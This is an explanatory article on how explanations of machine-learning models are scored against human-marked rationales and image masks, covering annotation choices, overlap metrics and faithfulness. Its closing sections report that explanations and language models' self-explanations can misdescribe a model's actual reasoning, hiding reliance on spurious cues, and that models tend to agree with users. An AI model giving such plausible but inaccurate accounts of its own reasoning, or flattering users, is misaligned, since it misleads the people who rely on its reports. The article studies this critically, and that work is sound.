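Measuring overlap can also reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. Suppose a hate speech detector has learned to flag every post that names a minority group. If most posts in the test set that name such a group are hateful, the detector will look accurate. But an explanation that highlights the group's name will overlap little with the annotations of people who marked the insults and threats as reasons. Jakobsen and colleagues describe this as checking whether models are "right for the right reasons". The check requires the explanation to be faithful, but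 it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

Plausibility is still a standard way to judge explanations of language models. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises its discussion of evaluation around plausibility and faithfulness.

A low score is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show whether the model, the explanation method or the annotation is at fault. Jakobsen and colleagues compared 16 models, most of them relatives of BERT, and found that the larger ones labelled texts more accurately but tended to overlap less with human rationales. Larger models may rely on evidence people wouldn't cite, but the trend depended on the explanation method. With a method based on attention, overlap fell significantly with size on all three datasets. With layerwise relevance propagation, it fell significantly on one and rose significantly on another.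 On that last dataset, the two methods gave opposite trends for the same models, so at least part of the pattern comes from the methods.

### Seven instructions for the same task

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, reviewed how the seven datasets in *ERASER* documented their annotations. They found a description of the workers but no detailed instructions for three datasets, and instructions but no worker qualifications for the other four. To see how much these details matter, they asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark the important words in 100 CoS-E questions and 100 short film-review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset. Three workers annotated each text, and they saw the correct label.

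Chiang and Lee first varied the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted. Among workers with rates above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the CoS-E annotations marked no words at all, although the instructions said that such work would be rejected. Among those with rates above 95 per cent, only 1.7 per cent did. They still found plainly bad annotations at every level, such as ones that marked only the first word, even when they required a qualification that Amazon gives to its best workers.

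They then set trial tasks and picked reliable workers by hand. This gives cleaner data, but the human standard now depends partly on what the researchers consider a sensible annotation. The selected workers received one of seven instructions. For SST-2, the table shows the share of words they marked and how well five explanation methods agreed with them:

| Instruction | Words marked | Gradient | Smooth gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
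|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parts that support the sentiment | 32% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| The same, with examples marking few words | 36% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
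| Parts critical for predicting the sentiment | 38% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Parts that support, with examples marking long phrases | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Smooth gradient averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how much the model's score changes. Each method highlighted as many words as the annotators had marked on average. Each method's agreement score is its kappa with whichever of the three annotators it matched best, which somewhat inflates the scores.

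The method that scored highest depended on the instructions workers received. Integrated gradients scored highest when workers imagined removing words, but well below both other gradient methods when workers had seen examples with long phrases. Its score fell almost steadily as workers marked more words, so the comparison partly measures how many words the annotators chose to mark. The plain gradient's score barely changed. Chiang and Lee give no margins of error for these 100 texts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

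Annotators agreed with each other most under the removal instruction, probably because it defines "important" as something a person can check. Agreement was much lower under the vaguer instructions, and adding examples did not raise it. Annotations made under different instructions mostly matched poorly.

On CoS-E, annotators agreed with each other more and most of these patterns disappeared. Gradient and smooth gradient scored highest under every instruction. The model answered only 48.5 per cent of those questions correctly, and Chiang and Lee suggest that explanations of such a weak model may be poor too.

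Careful wording alone doesn't determine how many words annotators highlight. Jakobsen and colleagues later used the removal instruction for CoS-E, hoping for short rationales. Their annotators marked 33 per cent of the words, compared with 20 per cent for Chiang and Lee's hand-picked workers.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

When several people mark the same text, researchers have to merge their selections or choose one. Suppose two more annotators mark the film review:

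| Human standard | Words | IoU with "plot", "tedious", "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | tedious, wooden, dull, early | 0.40 |
| Second annotator | tedious, dull | 0.67 |
| Third annotator | plot, tedious, wooden | 0.50 |
| Majority | tedious, wooden, dull | 0.50 |
| Union | plot, tedious, wooden, dull, early | 0.60 |

The same explanation passes the 0.5 threshold against the union but fails against the first annotator. Against the majority, it scores exactly 0.5, so it passes only if the rule is "at least 0.5" rather than "above 0.5".

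Most work on hate speech uses the words that a majority of annotators marked. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for instance, keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), which studies how rationales help to train models, prefers the union of all annotators' rationales to the rationale of a single annotator, who may mark too little.

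A graded or "soft" rationale scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it, which preserves their disagreement. In the example, "tedious" gets 1, "wooden" and "dull" get 2/3, and "plot" and "early" get 1/3. Highlighting "plot" is an error by the majority standard, but the soft rationale shows that one in three annotators marked it as a reason.

Muscato and colleagues compared these choices on two hate speech datasets. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, and HateBRXplain has 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians with two expert annotators each. The average IoU between annotators was 0.35 on the English posts and 0.67 on the Portuguese comments. So on a typical English post, one annotator's highlights would fail the 0.5 threshold when judged against another's.

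The explanations were attention weights from versions of BERT that the researchers had trained to attend to the words people marked. In masked rationale prediction (MRP), the model first learns to fill in hidden parts of the human rationale and then learns the labels. In supervised rational attention (SRA), it learns both together. On HateXplain, some of the results were:

| Training method | Rationale used in training | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | Area under the curve |
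|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| MRP | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| MRP | Soft | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| SRA | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA | Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| SRA | Soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

For MRP, the majority rationale gives by far the worst IoU-F1 and by far the best area under the curve, which Muscato and colleagues use as their soft score. A researcher who reported only one of these scores could argue for or against the majority rationale. Across about ten configurations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.01 on the English data and 0.35 on the Portuguese data.

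The overlap results are mixed, although Muscato and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft scores favour softer rationales. On the Portuguese comments, SRA trained on hard rationales had the highest IoU-F1 (0.716), token F1 (0.745) and area under the curve (0.831). On HateXplain, a model trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IoU-F1 (0.557), and changing the formula that penalised SRA's errors on soft rationales lowered its IoU-F1 from 0.530 to 0.372. The researchers trained with only one random seed, so small differences in scores may not hold with another.

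Soft rationales also preserve careless annotations. If one of three annotators clicks at random, as some workers in Chiang and Lee's study seemed to, each random word gets a weight of 1/3, the same as a word that one careful annotator chose. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can come from errors and unreliable annotators as well as differences of opinion. Averaging may also produce a rationale that matches nobody's reasoning. If one person objects to an insult and another to an implied threat, the soft rationale gives each half weight, although neither person considered both.

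People still disagree when asked to rate explanations directly. Muscato and colleagues again found low agreement in a small study with five raters and 40 posts. For one post, two raters gave the highlights 4 out of 5 for plausibility, and the other three gave 3, 2 and 1.

### Whose reasons set the standard

People can agree on a label for different reasons. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) reports this for individual annotators, but it had too few of them to generalise. Jakobsen and colleagues looked for differences between groups, using annotations from 744 people on two sentiment datasets and CoS-E. They recruited equal numbers of Black, Latino and White annotators, half under 36 and half over 37. Each person chose a label and marked the words that supported it. The researchers compared the marked words only on texts where all six groups had chosen the same label, which left between 152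 and 209 texts per dataset.

On the sentiment datasets, the models' explanations generally overlapped more with the rationales of older annotators and of White annotators. On SST-2, however, young White annotators had a higher median overlap than older White annotators. CoS-E showed no large group differences. The average token F1 was 0.29. The gap between a model's best and worst group averaged 0.054, which is fairly small but about a fifth of the average score.

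Only one person from each group annotated each text, so some of the difference on any text is between individuals rather than groups. Many people whom the recruitment site listed as Latino also described themselves as White, and the researchers replaced annotators whose answers did not match the site's listing. The groups in the study are therefore more distinct than the populations they represent.

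These results may not carry over to current language models. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared the labels that language models and people gave in content moderation, and found that the groups of people whose labels were closest to a model's differed from model to model. It did not compare highlighted words.

Scores can also differ by the group a text is about. Talukdar and colleagues sorted HateXplain posts by the group each one targets and measured the largest gap in average overlap between any two groups. Training a model to match human rationales while keeping information about the target group out of its internal representation substantially reduced the gap. Groups with few posts have noisier averages, which can widen the largest gap by chance.

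### Language models as annotators

A language model can mark words much more cheaply than a person. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models and people mark errors in automatically written reports and in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. For the reports, crowd workers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60. Models and people agreed only moderately overall, but on the reports the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

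Kasner and colleagues then checked samples of the annotations and judged 49.5 per cent of the models' annotations fully correct, compared with 45 per cent of those by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. The models' correct annotations overlapped with the human ones on only 24 per cent of characters, or 51 per cent when the category of error did not have to match. An overlap score would therefore have counted much of this correct annotation as wrong.

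*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that four newer language models agreed with people about the location of translation errors significantly less than people agreed with one another.

Some researchers also already use language models to mark the reason for a label, which is a different task from marking an error. *Learning to Explain* (2026) and *LIME-LLM* (2026) both score explanations against rationales that a language model wrote for SST-2 and for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Two people checked a sample of these rationales, and their agreement was 0.84 on 195 SST-2 texts and 0.64 on 51 CoLA sentences. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Both papers compare them with 0.46 for the human rationales in HateXplain.

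The comparison favours the language model's rationales because the two checkers reviewed words the model had already chosen, while the HateXplain annotators started from unmarked posts. People who see the same suggestion tend to agree. SST-2 is also easier, since people are unlikely to disagree about a word like "excellent". A fairer check would have people mark the same texts without seeing the model's choices, then measure how much the two sets of highlights overlap.

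## A benchmark of images and texts marked by ten people each

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, collected marks from ten people for every image and text and counted how many chose each pixel or word. Annotators can draw a boundary anywhere in a photograph, whereas in a text they only choose which words to highlight. Two people who both recognise a cat by its face will therefore still mark slightly different pixels.

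| Source | Items | What the marks explain |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 1,000 | 20 kinds of object, 50 images each |
| ImageNet photographs | 100 | 20 kinds of object, 5 images each |
| Newsgroup posts | 200 | Whether the topic is medicine or electronics |
| IMDB film reviews | 200 | Whether the review is positive or negative |

### From ten selections to one mask

Workers on Mechanical Turk received $0.40 for marking 12 images or 12 texts, including two that served as an attention check. They used the mouse to circle the areas of an image that explain the named object. In film reviews, they selected the words and phrases that explain the sentiment. At this rate, all the marks cost about $600 before Amazon's fees.

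The workers earned about $10 an hour on average, which implies about 12 seconds per item. That is long enough to circle a dog's head but too short to read an average IMDb review, which has about 230 words. If the texts took about as long as the images, the workers must have skimmed many of the texts they marked.

Software layers the ten selections and scores each pixel from 0 to 1 by the fraction of workers who marked it. If all ten mark a cat's face and four mark its chest, the face gets 1 and the chest gets 0.4. Words get scores the same way, like the soft rationales used for hate speech. The scores measure agreement among workers, so the chest does not necessarily matter 40 per cent as much as the face.

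Two of the researchers also traced the exact outline of each object, and the software deleted any marks outside it. This removes accidental marks, but also ones that workers made on purpose. A worker who thinks the rails help to identify a train can't include them in the mask, so a saliency map that highlights the rails will always lose points.

### Mean absolute error on four pixels

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the saliency map and the mask:

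MAE = (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Here n is the number of pixels, sᵢ is the saliency score of pixel i, and hᵢ is its value in the human mask, with both scaled from 0 to 1. Mohseni and colleagues use 1 − MAE as the score, so higher is better. Unlike IoU, this score requires no cut-off.

Suppose a picture of a cat has only four pixels. The first two rows of the table give the human standards, and the others give three invented saliency maps.

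| | Face | Chest | Tail | Grass | Score against graded mask | Score against outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded mask | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Outline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Map of the face and chest | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Map of the whole cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Map of the grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The map of the whole cat matches the outline perfectly. Against the graded mask, it is off by 0.6 on the chest and 0.8 on the tail, so its MAE is 1.4/4 = 0.35 and its score is 0.65.

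An outline shows where the cat is, while the graded mask shows which parts people think make it recognisable. In the real annotations of living things, workers were more likely to select facial features. A model that uses a cat's whole body therefore scores lower against the graded mask, even though it isn't making a mistake. The outline is better for checking whether a model has relied on the background, while the graded mask is more useful for finding explanations that resemble the ones people would give.

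Some benchmarks substitute outlines for human reasons. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) do this in three of their eight image datasets. They argue that an outline covers the areas a person would point to when asked to explain the label.

MAE also counts every pixel that is blank in both the map and the mask as agreement. If a cat fills a tenth of a photograph, a map with one bright pixel in the wrong corner scores about 0.90 against the outline, although its IoU is 0. Mohseni and colleagues write that a map with no overlap has an MAE of 1, but this is true only if the map and mask together fill the whole image. The map of the grass doesn't overlap the graded mask, and its MAE is 0.65. Scores for large and small objects are therefore hard to compare.

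### Scoring Grad-CAM against masks and outlines

Mohseni and colleagues tested the benchmark on 100 of its 1,500 items, all photographs of cats or dogs from PASCAL VOC. They used Grad-CAM to explain VGG-19, a convolutional network, and scored each heatmap against both the graded mask and the outline.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.896, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some of this agreement comes from the design, because the mask always lies inside the outline and the size of the animal affects both scores.

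The regression line relating the two scores differed significantly from a line on which they would be equal. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the graded mask contains additional information. The test can't establish this, because two scores can differ in scale and still carry the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The comparison with people's ratings is better evidence for it.

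An earlier version of the benchmark gave annotators a more specific instruction. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) asked ten people to circle the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they couldn't recognise it. Compared with these marks on 100 ImageNet images, LIME's explanations had a recall of 0.58 but a precision of only 0.39.

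The 2021 instructions no longer mention removing anything. Chiang and Lee found that annotators of film reviews agreed most when they had to imagine removing words, so the newer wording may have made the masks less consistent.

### Overlap scores and people's own ratings

In a separate study, 200 Mechanical Turk workers rated the same Grad-CAM heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well "the AI" explained the object. Each worker rated ten of the test images, so each image received about 20 ratings.

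| Standard | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Graded mask | 0.428 |
| Outline | 0.268 |

The correlation of 0.268 may be a misprint. The paper gives the same number as the intercept of the regression line for outlines, with a slope of 0.313. In the other two comparisons, the slope and the correlation are identical, so the correct figure is probably 0.313. The graded mask would still have the higher correlation.

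Overlap scores are supposed to measure plausibility, which these workers rated directly. Overlap with the graded mask accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in their ratings (0.428 squared), so the score was a weak proxy even for plausibility, at least for one explanation method on cats and dogs.

Mohseni and colleagues attribute part of the gap to biases in the ratings. No worker rated any heatmap below 3, although several heatmaps scored under 0.3 against both standards. The low-scoring heatmaps came from photographs with more than one animal, where Grad-CAM had highlighted only one. They suggest that workers were not paying enough attention. But the workers may have been right and the overlap score too strict, since one dog is enough to justify the label "dog".

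Workers were also less critical of heatmaps that highlighted background than of heatmaps that missed parts of the animal. This matters because highlighted background can be a sign that the model has learned the wrong thing, such as recognising sheep by the grass around them. The harsher ratings for missing parts seem to conflict with the mild ratings for heatmaps that missed a whole animal. Perhaps people expect an explanation to cover the whole of the animal it points to, but not every animal in the picture.

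Another group gave LIME's explanations of the same images lower ratings than Grad-CAM's received. The relationship between ratings and MAE also differed significantly between the methods. Mohseni and colleagues think appearance influenced the ratings, because LIME highlights jagged patches while Grad-CAM produces smooth heatmaps. But the two methods also highlight different parts of the image. Showing people the same map in smooth and blocky versions would separate the effect of appearance from the effect of content.

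### Sharpening a blurred image

Direct marking shows which areas people believe are important, but not whether those areas are enough to recognise anything. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, included a check for this in VQA-HAT, a dataset for models that answer questions about images. Workers saw a blurred photograph and a question, and rubbed parts of the image with the mouse to sharpen them. Other people then tried to answer the question from the partly sharpened image.

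| What the first worker saw | Correct answers by the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, question, answer and original image | 71.2% |
| No sharpening: the second group saw the original | 80.0% |

Workers who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped too soon. If the question was how many players were in a picture, they might sharpen two and miss a third. Workers who could see the original found it hard to imagine what someone without it would need. Das and colleagues therefore showed workers the answer but not the original, and collected maps for almost 60,000 question-image pairs. The second group did nearly as well with these maps as with the full photographs.

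Sharpening also shows that the important area depends on the question. For one photograph of a game, people sharpened the floor when asked about the surface, and the player and racket when asked which game it was. The Mohseni benchmark has one mask per object, so it can't record this difference.

The maps don't show the smallest area a person needs. Das and colleagues point out that if a region is enough to answer a question, any region containing it is enough too. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) mentions that people may also add noise by sharpening irrelevant areas while exploring.

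Das and colleagues compared the human maps with the attention maps of two question-answering models. They reduced every map to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by importance and correlated the rankings. They repeated the comparison without the human maps that resembled a central spot, to see how much the centre of the image mattered.

| Map compared with the human maps | All human maps | Without centred human maps |
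|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Prediction of where people look when given no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Spot in the centre of every image | 0.458 | |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | |

A spot in the centre of the image matched people's marks better than either model did, although it doesn't depend on the image or the question. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and people tend to ask about it. Reports of overlap scores for images should therefore include the score for a central spot.

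### Guessing an image from its explanation

In *Eye into AI*, Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) turned the evaluation into a game, which 50 people played with 39 images. All the explanations were for the image classifier GoogLeNet and came from LIME, Grad-CAM or feature visualisation, which generates abstract pictures that strongly activate parts of the network.

Players first acted as explainers. They saw an image and ten fragments of its explanation in random order, the five that the explanation method ranked highest and the five it ranked lowest. They picked the four they thought would best help someone else guess the image. Players took 86 per cent of their picks from the top five with Grad-CAM, 68.5 per cent with LIME and 59 per cent with feature visualisation, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random picking.

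In the other role, players guessed an unseen image from its fragments, with a new fragment appearing every ten seconds. After one fragment, 54 per cent guessed correctly with Grad-CAM and 36 per cent with LIME, compared with 8 and 6 per cent for random fragments of the same kinds. After four fragments, the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was no longer significant. Only 20 per cent guessed correctly with feature visualisation after all four.

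The guessing rounds measure how little of an image a person needs to recognise it, and the wrong guesses show what people mistake a fragment for. One player who saw fragments of broccoli guessed lettuce and spinach. A mask drawn by someone who can see the whole image doesn't reveal that confusion.

The game doesn't test the explainers' choices, because guessers saw the fragments that the method had ranked highest. It also needs new players for every explanation method. And players could succeed without understanding the model, because they had to guess the image and GoogLeNet had classified every image correctly. Morrison and colleagues recommend that future versions include misclassified images and ask players which class the model predicted.

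### Human maps and current models

Researchers still compare newer models with human maps, but they mostly use datasets other than the Mohseni benchmark. *There is More to Attention* (2025) scores explanations of vision transformers against SALICON, a set of maps that people made by moving a mouse over images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses ClickMe, in which players highlight the parts of an image that identify an object. Like Mohseni's annotators, ClickMe players favour the "front" or "face" of things, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that as image networks became more accurate than people, the networks' maps became less like ClickMe's.

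VQA-HAT is now used with models that write full answers. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, applied several explanation methods to the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. The rank correlation with the human maps ranged from −0.15 to 0.25 depending on the method, so the score doesn't depend on the model alone. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, had found a correlation of −0.20 for other models, using a method that searches for the few most influential regions. They consider human attention of little relevance for analysing models because networks often reach decisions differently from people.

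Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark does not measure how faithful explanations are to the model. They assume that the explanations it scores are already faithful.

Even a faithful map can score badly if the model uses different evidence from people. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "clay" when asked what type of court a tennis photograph showed. Shen's method highlighted the orange surface and the lines, while the human map concentrated on the player.

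But a model's output can depend on what people consider important even when the correlation is low. The model's confidence fell slightly faster when Shen deleted the areas people had sharpened than when he deleted those his own method highlighted, and much faster than when he deleted those the older methods highlighted.

Eye tracking records where people look without asking them to choose, but individuals differ a great deal. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 images and compared the results with models including Qwen3.5. The correlation between where two people looked during the same task averaged only about 0.25 to 0.27. Where they looked also depended on whether they had to describe the scene or say what someone in it was paying attention to.

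In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also recorded gaze, from 20 participants, but they compared people's answers with those of models such as GPT-6 Luna. This works even without access to a model's internal attention.

People can also mark completely different parts of an image for equally good reasons. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked three experts to mark what makes a photograph's composition "horizontal", "diagonal" and so on. For the same horizon, one expert might mark the sky and another the ground. If ten workers split evenly between the two, layering their marks would give every pixel a value of 0.5. A map of the sky, a map of the ground and a blank map would then all have an MAE of 0.5.

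Dadras and colleagues avoid this by comparing each mask with the first expert's and swapping its marked and unmarked areas if that improves the agreement. They then take the majority. An expert whose marks were held out scored 0.867 against this majority mask on Dice, another name for F1, while Qwen3-VL scored 0.395 when it chose from numbered regions. The swap suits a horizon, where either side can define the line, but for a cat it could turn a mask of the background into a mask of the animal.

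## Why a human-like explanation can misdescribe the model

Annotators mark words and image regions without running the model that researchers later want to explain, so the model affects an overlap score only through what the explanation highlights. The main objection to overlap scores follows from this in three steps:

1. Human marks record what people consider good reasons for a label.
2. A model may arrive at the label from a cue that no person would give as a reason.
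3. An explanation that correctly reports this cue scores badly, while one that substitutes a human-like reason scores well.

### Four explanations of one review

In another invented review, a viewer writes, "Watched this on DVD. The plot is tedious and the ending dull." An annotator marks "tedious" and "dull". Two models label the review negative. One relies on those two words, while the other relies only on "DVD" because it has learned that reviews mentioning DVDs are usually negative.

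| Model relies on | Explanation highlights | Faithful? | IoU | Does the score mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious, dull | tedious, dull | Yes | 1 | No |
| tedious, dull | DVD | No | 0 | No |
| DVD | DVD | Yes | 0 | Yes, it penalises a correct report |
| DVD | tedious, dull | No | 1 | Yes, it rewards an invented reason |

Overlap ranks the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one for the first model but below it for the second. A researcher who chose an explanation method by its score would therefore pick the one that hides the second model's fault. The score can't distinguish the two cases, because the first and last rows highlight identical words. The researcher also can't easily check which kind of model they have, since anyone who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation.

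Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, present a similar grid and call the problem "the pitfall of plausibility". They mark the last case "uncertain" because an unfaithful explanation could highlight any words. If it highlighted "plot" and "ending", it would score 0 too. The risk is greatest when something pushes explanations towards the words people prefer.

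Wang and Wang showed the problem in a real model whose calculation anyone can inspect. It recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results for each digit. The products are a faithful explanation because they are the whole calculation. Wang and Wang scored them with the pointing game, which counts how often the pixel with the largest product falls inside a box around the digit.

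The original model scored 100 per cent in the pointing game. Wang and Wang then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to every digit's total. All the totals rose by the same amount, so the model's labels and its accuracy of 79.51 per cent stayed the same, but its pointing game score fell to 0.

This example is weaker than the drop suggests, because a pixel that raises every total equally doesn't affect which digit the model predicts. An explanation of why the model predicted 7 rather than 1 would give that pixel a value of zero, so the pointing game's penalty for a map that ranked it first was arguably correct.

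In a more convincing experiment, Wang and Wang altered photographs in ways that people cannot see but that push a network towards the correct label. An untrained VGG-16 network labelled 0.1 per cent of the original photographs correctly and 99.96 per cent of the altered ones. A trained VGG-16 labelled 72 per cent of the originals correctly. No annotator could have marked the cue that the untrained network used. Wang and Wang argue that it would be unfair to blame Grad-CAM for its unconvincing heatmaps here, since the network was not using anything people would recognise.

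### The ethical objection

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also exclude human-provided labels, because these reflect what the model ought to do, and researchers need to explain its wrong outputs as well as its right ones.

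They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. If the model relied on the defendant's postcode but the explanation cited earlier convictions, the judge would have no reason to look further.

Even an explanation that helps people may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's output.

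In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer. People explain things for different purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading. Someone who asks how a model reached a decision wants to understand the decision, but a system designed to give plausible explanations is built to persuade. These aims conflict when the decision is wrong, because a plausible explanation makes the mistake look reasonable instead of exposing it, as a faithful one would. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie, and conclude that "modeling and pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue".

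Their example is a model whose first part selects words from a film review and whose second part computes the label from those words alone. Developers have trained the first part to select the words that people would. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label. But the first part passes on only "disappointed", which people would accept as a reason, so the explanation conceals the model's prejudice.

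This explanation is also faithful by the usual standard for such models, because the second component received no other input. Proving which words the second component received therefore doesn't show why the first one selected them. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden information of this kind in real two-part models by training a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. On IMDb reviews, it predicted one model's label 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They note that this shows the model could have used the positions, but doesn't prove that it did.

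The comparison with lying goes too far if it implies that a classifier has intentions. Responsibility lies with developers who reward human-like reasons and then present them as the model's own. The objection also applies much more to optimising for plausibility than to measuring it, since a researcher who reports an overlap score and calls it plausibility does not mislead anyone.

### Training models to match human marks

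Optimising for overlap has measurable effects. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that a model could use to guess the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a background that tended to go with one type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images. They then tested the models on images where the shortcuts were random, so relying on them no longer helped.

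Some training methods rewarded the model when its saliency map concentrated on the clothing. They raised the share of the map's total score that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Another method also used the outline of the clothing, but trained the model on images with everything else removed. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but increased the map's overlap with the clothing less than the other methods did.

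Dembinsky and colleagues explain the difference with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Rewarding the maps changed them more than it changed what the model relied on.

In a case similar to the DVD example, a model that relied on a coloured square in images of clothing could have saliency maps that highlighted the square. These maps were faithful to the model but scored badly against the outline of the clothing. After extra training that combined several methods, the model relied less on the square and its maps moved towards the clothing, but the maps did worse on a test of faithfulness. The researchers think the maps had changed more than the model's reliance on the square had. The images were artificial, so the size of the effect may differ with natural shortcuts.

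### Language models that explain themselves

People now often ask a language model to explain its answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call these replies self-explanations and describe them as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". The explanations are convincing because developers train language models to be coherent and helpful, and because the models tend to agree with users. But a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it computed that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

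Self-explanations look more plausible when people judge them than when they are scored by their overlap with human annotations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked five language models to name the words that justified a label, then compared those words with those human annotators had marked. They also applied three attribution methods, which score words using the model's attention or gradients, to the models whose internals they could access. The texts came from e-SNLI, FEVER and a set of 100 medical biographies labelled with the person's occupation. The table gives F1 as a percentage, with each selection limited to the number of words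 the annotators had marked.

| | e-SNLI | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B, asked | 40.1 | 26.2 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B, best attribution method | 46.5 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, asked | 45.7 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, best attribution method | 35.4 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, asked | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, best attribution method | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
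| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked | 46.1 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |

On FEVER, all three smaller models named words that matched the annotators' choices less well than random words did. One e-SNLI example pairs a sentence about five children playing soccer with the statement that ten children are playing. The annotators marked "five" and "ten", while Llama-3 named "children" and "playing". These models are much weaker than current ones, and GPT-4 Turbo already scored highest on every dataset, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

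For the overlap scores, Fayyaz and colleagues asked each model to explain the correct label, even when the model had predicted a different one. Before further training, the three smaller models were close to random guessing on e-SNLI and FEVER, so many of their explanations justified labels they had not predicted. Such an explanation can match a human rationale perfectly, but it can't explain why the model predicted a different label.

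Further training on e-SNLI made Llama-3 much more accurate. However, the overlap between the words it named as its explanation and the human annotations fell from 43.1 to 30.0, while the overlap for its best attribution method rose from 44.6 to 49.2. The model's self-explanations therefore did not reflect what it had learned about the task.

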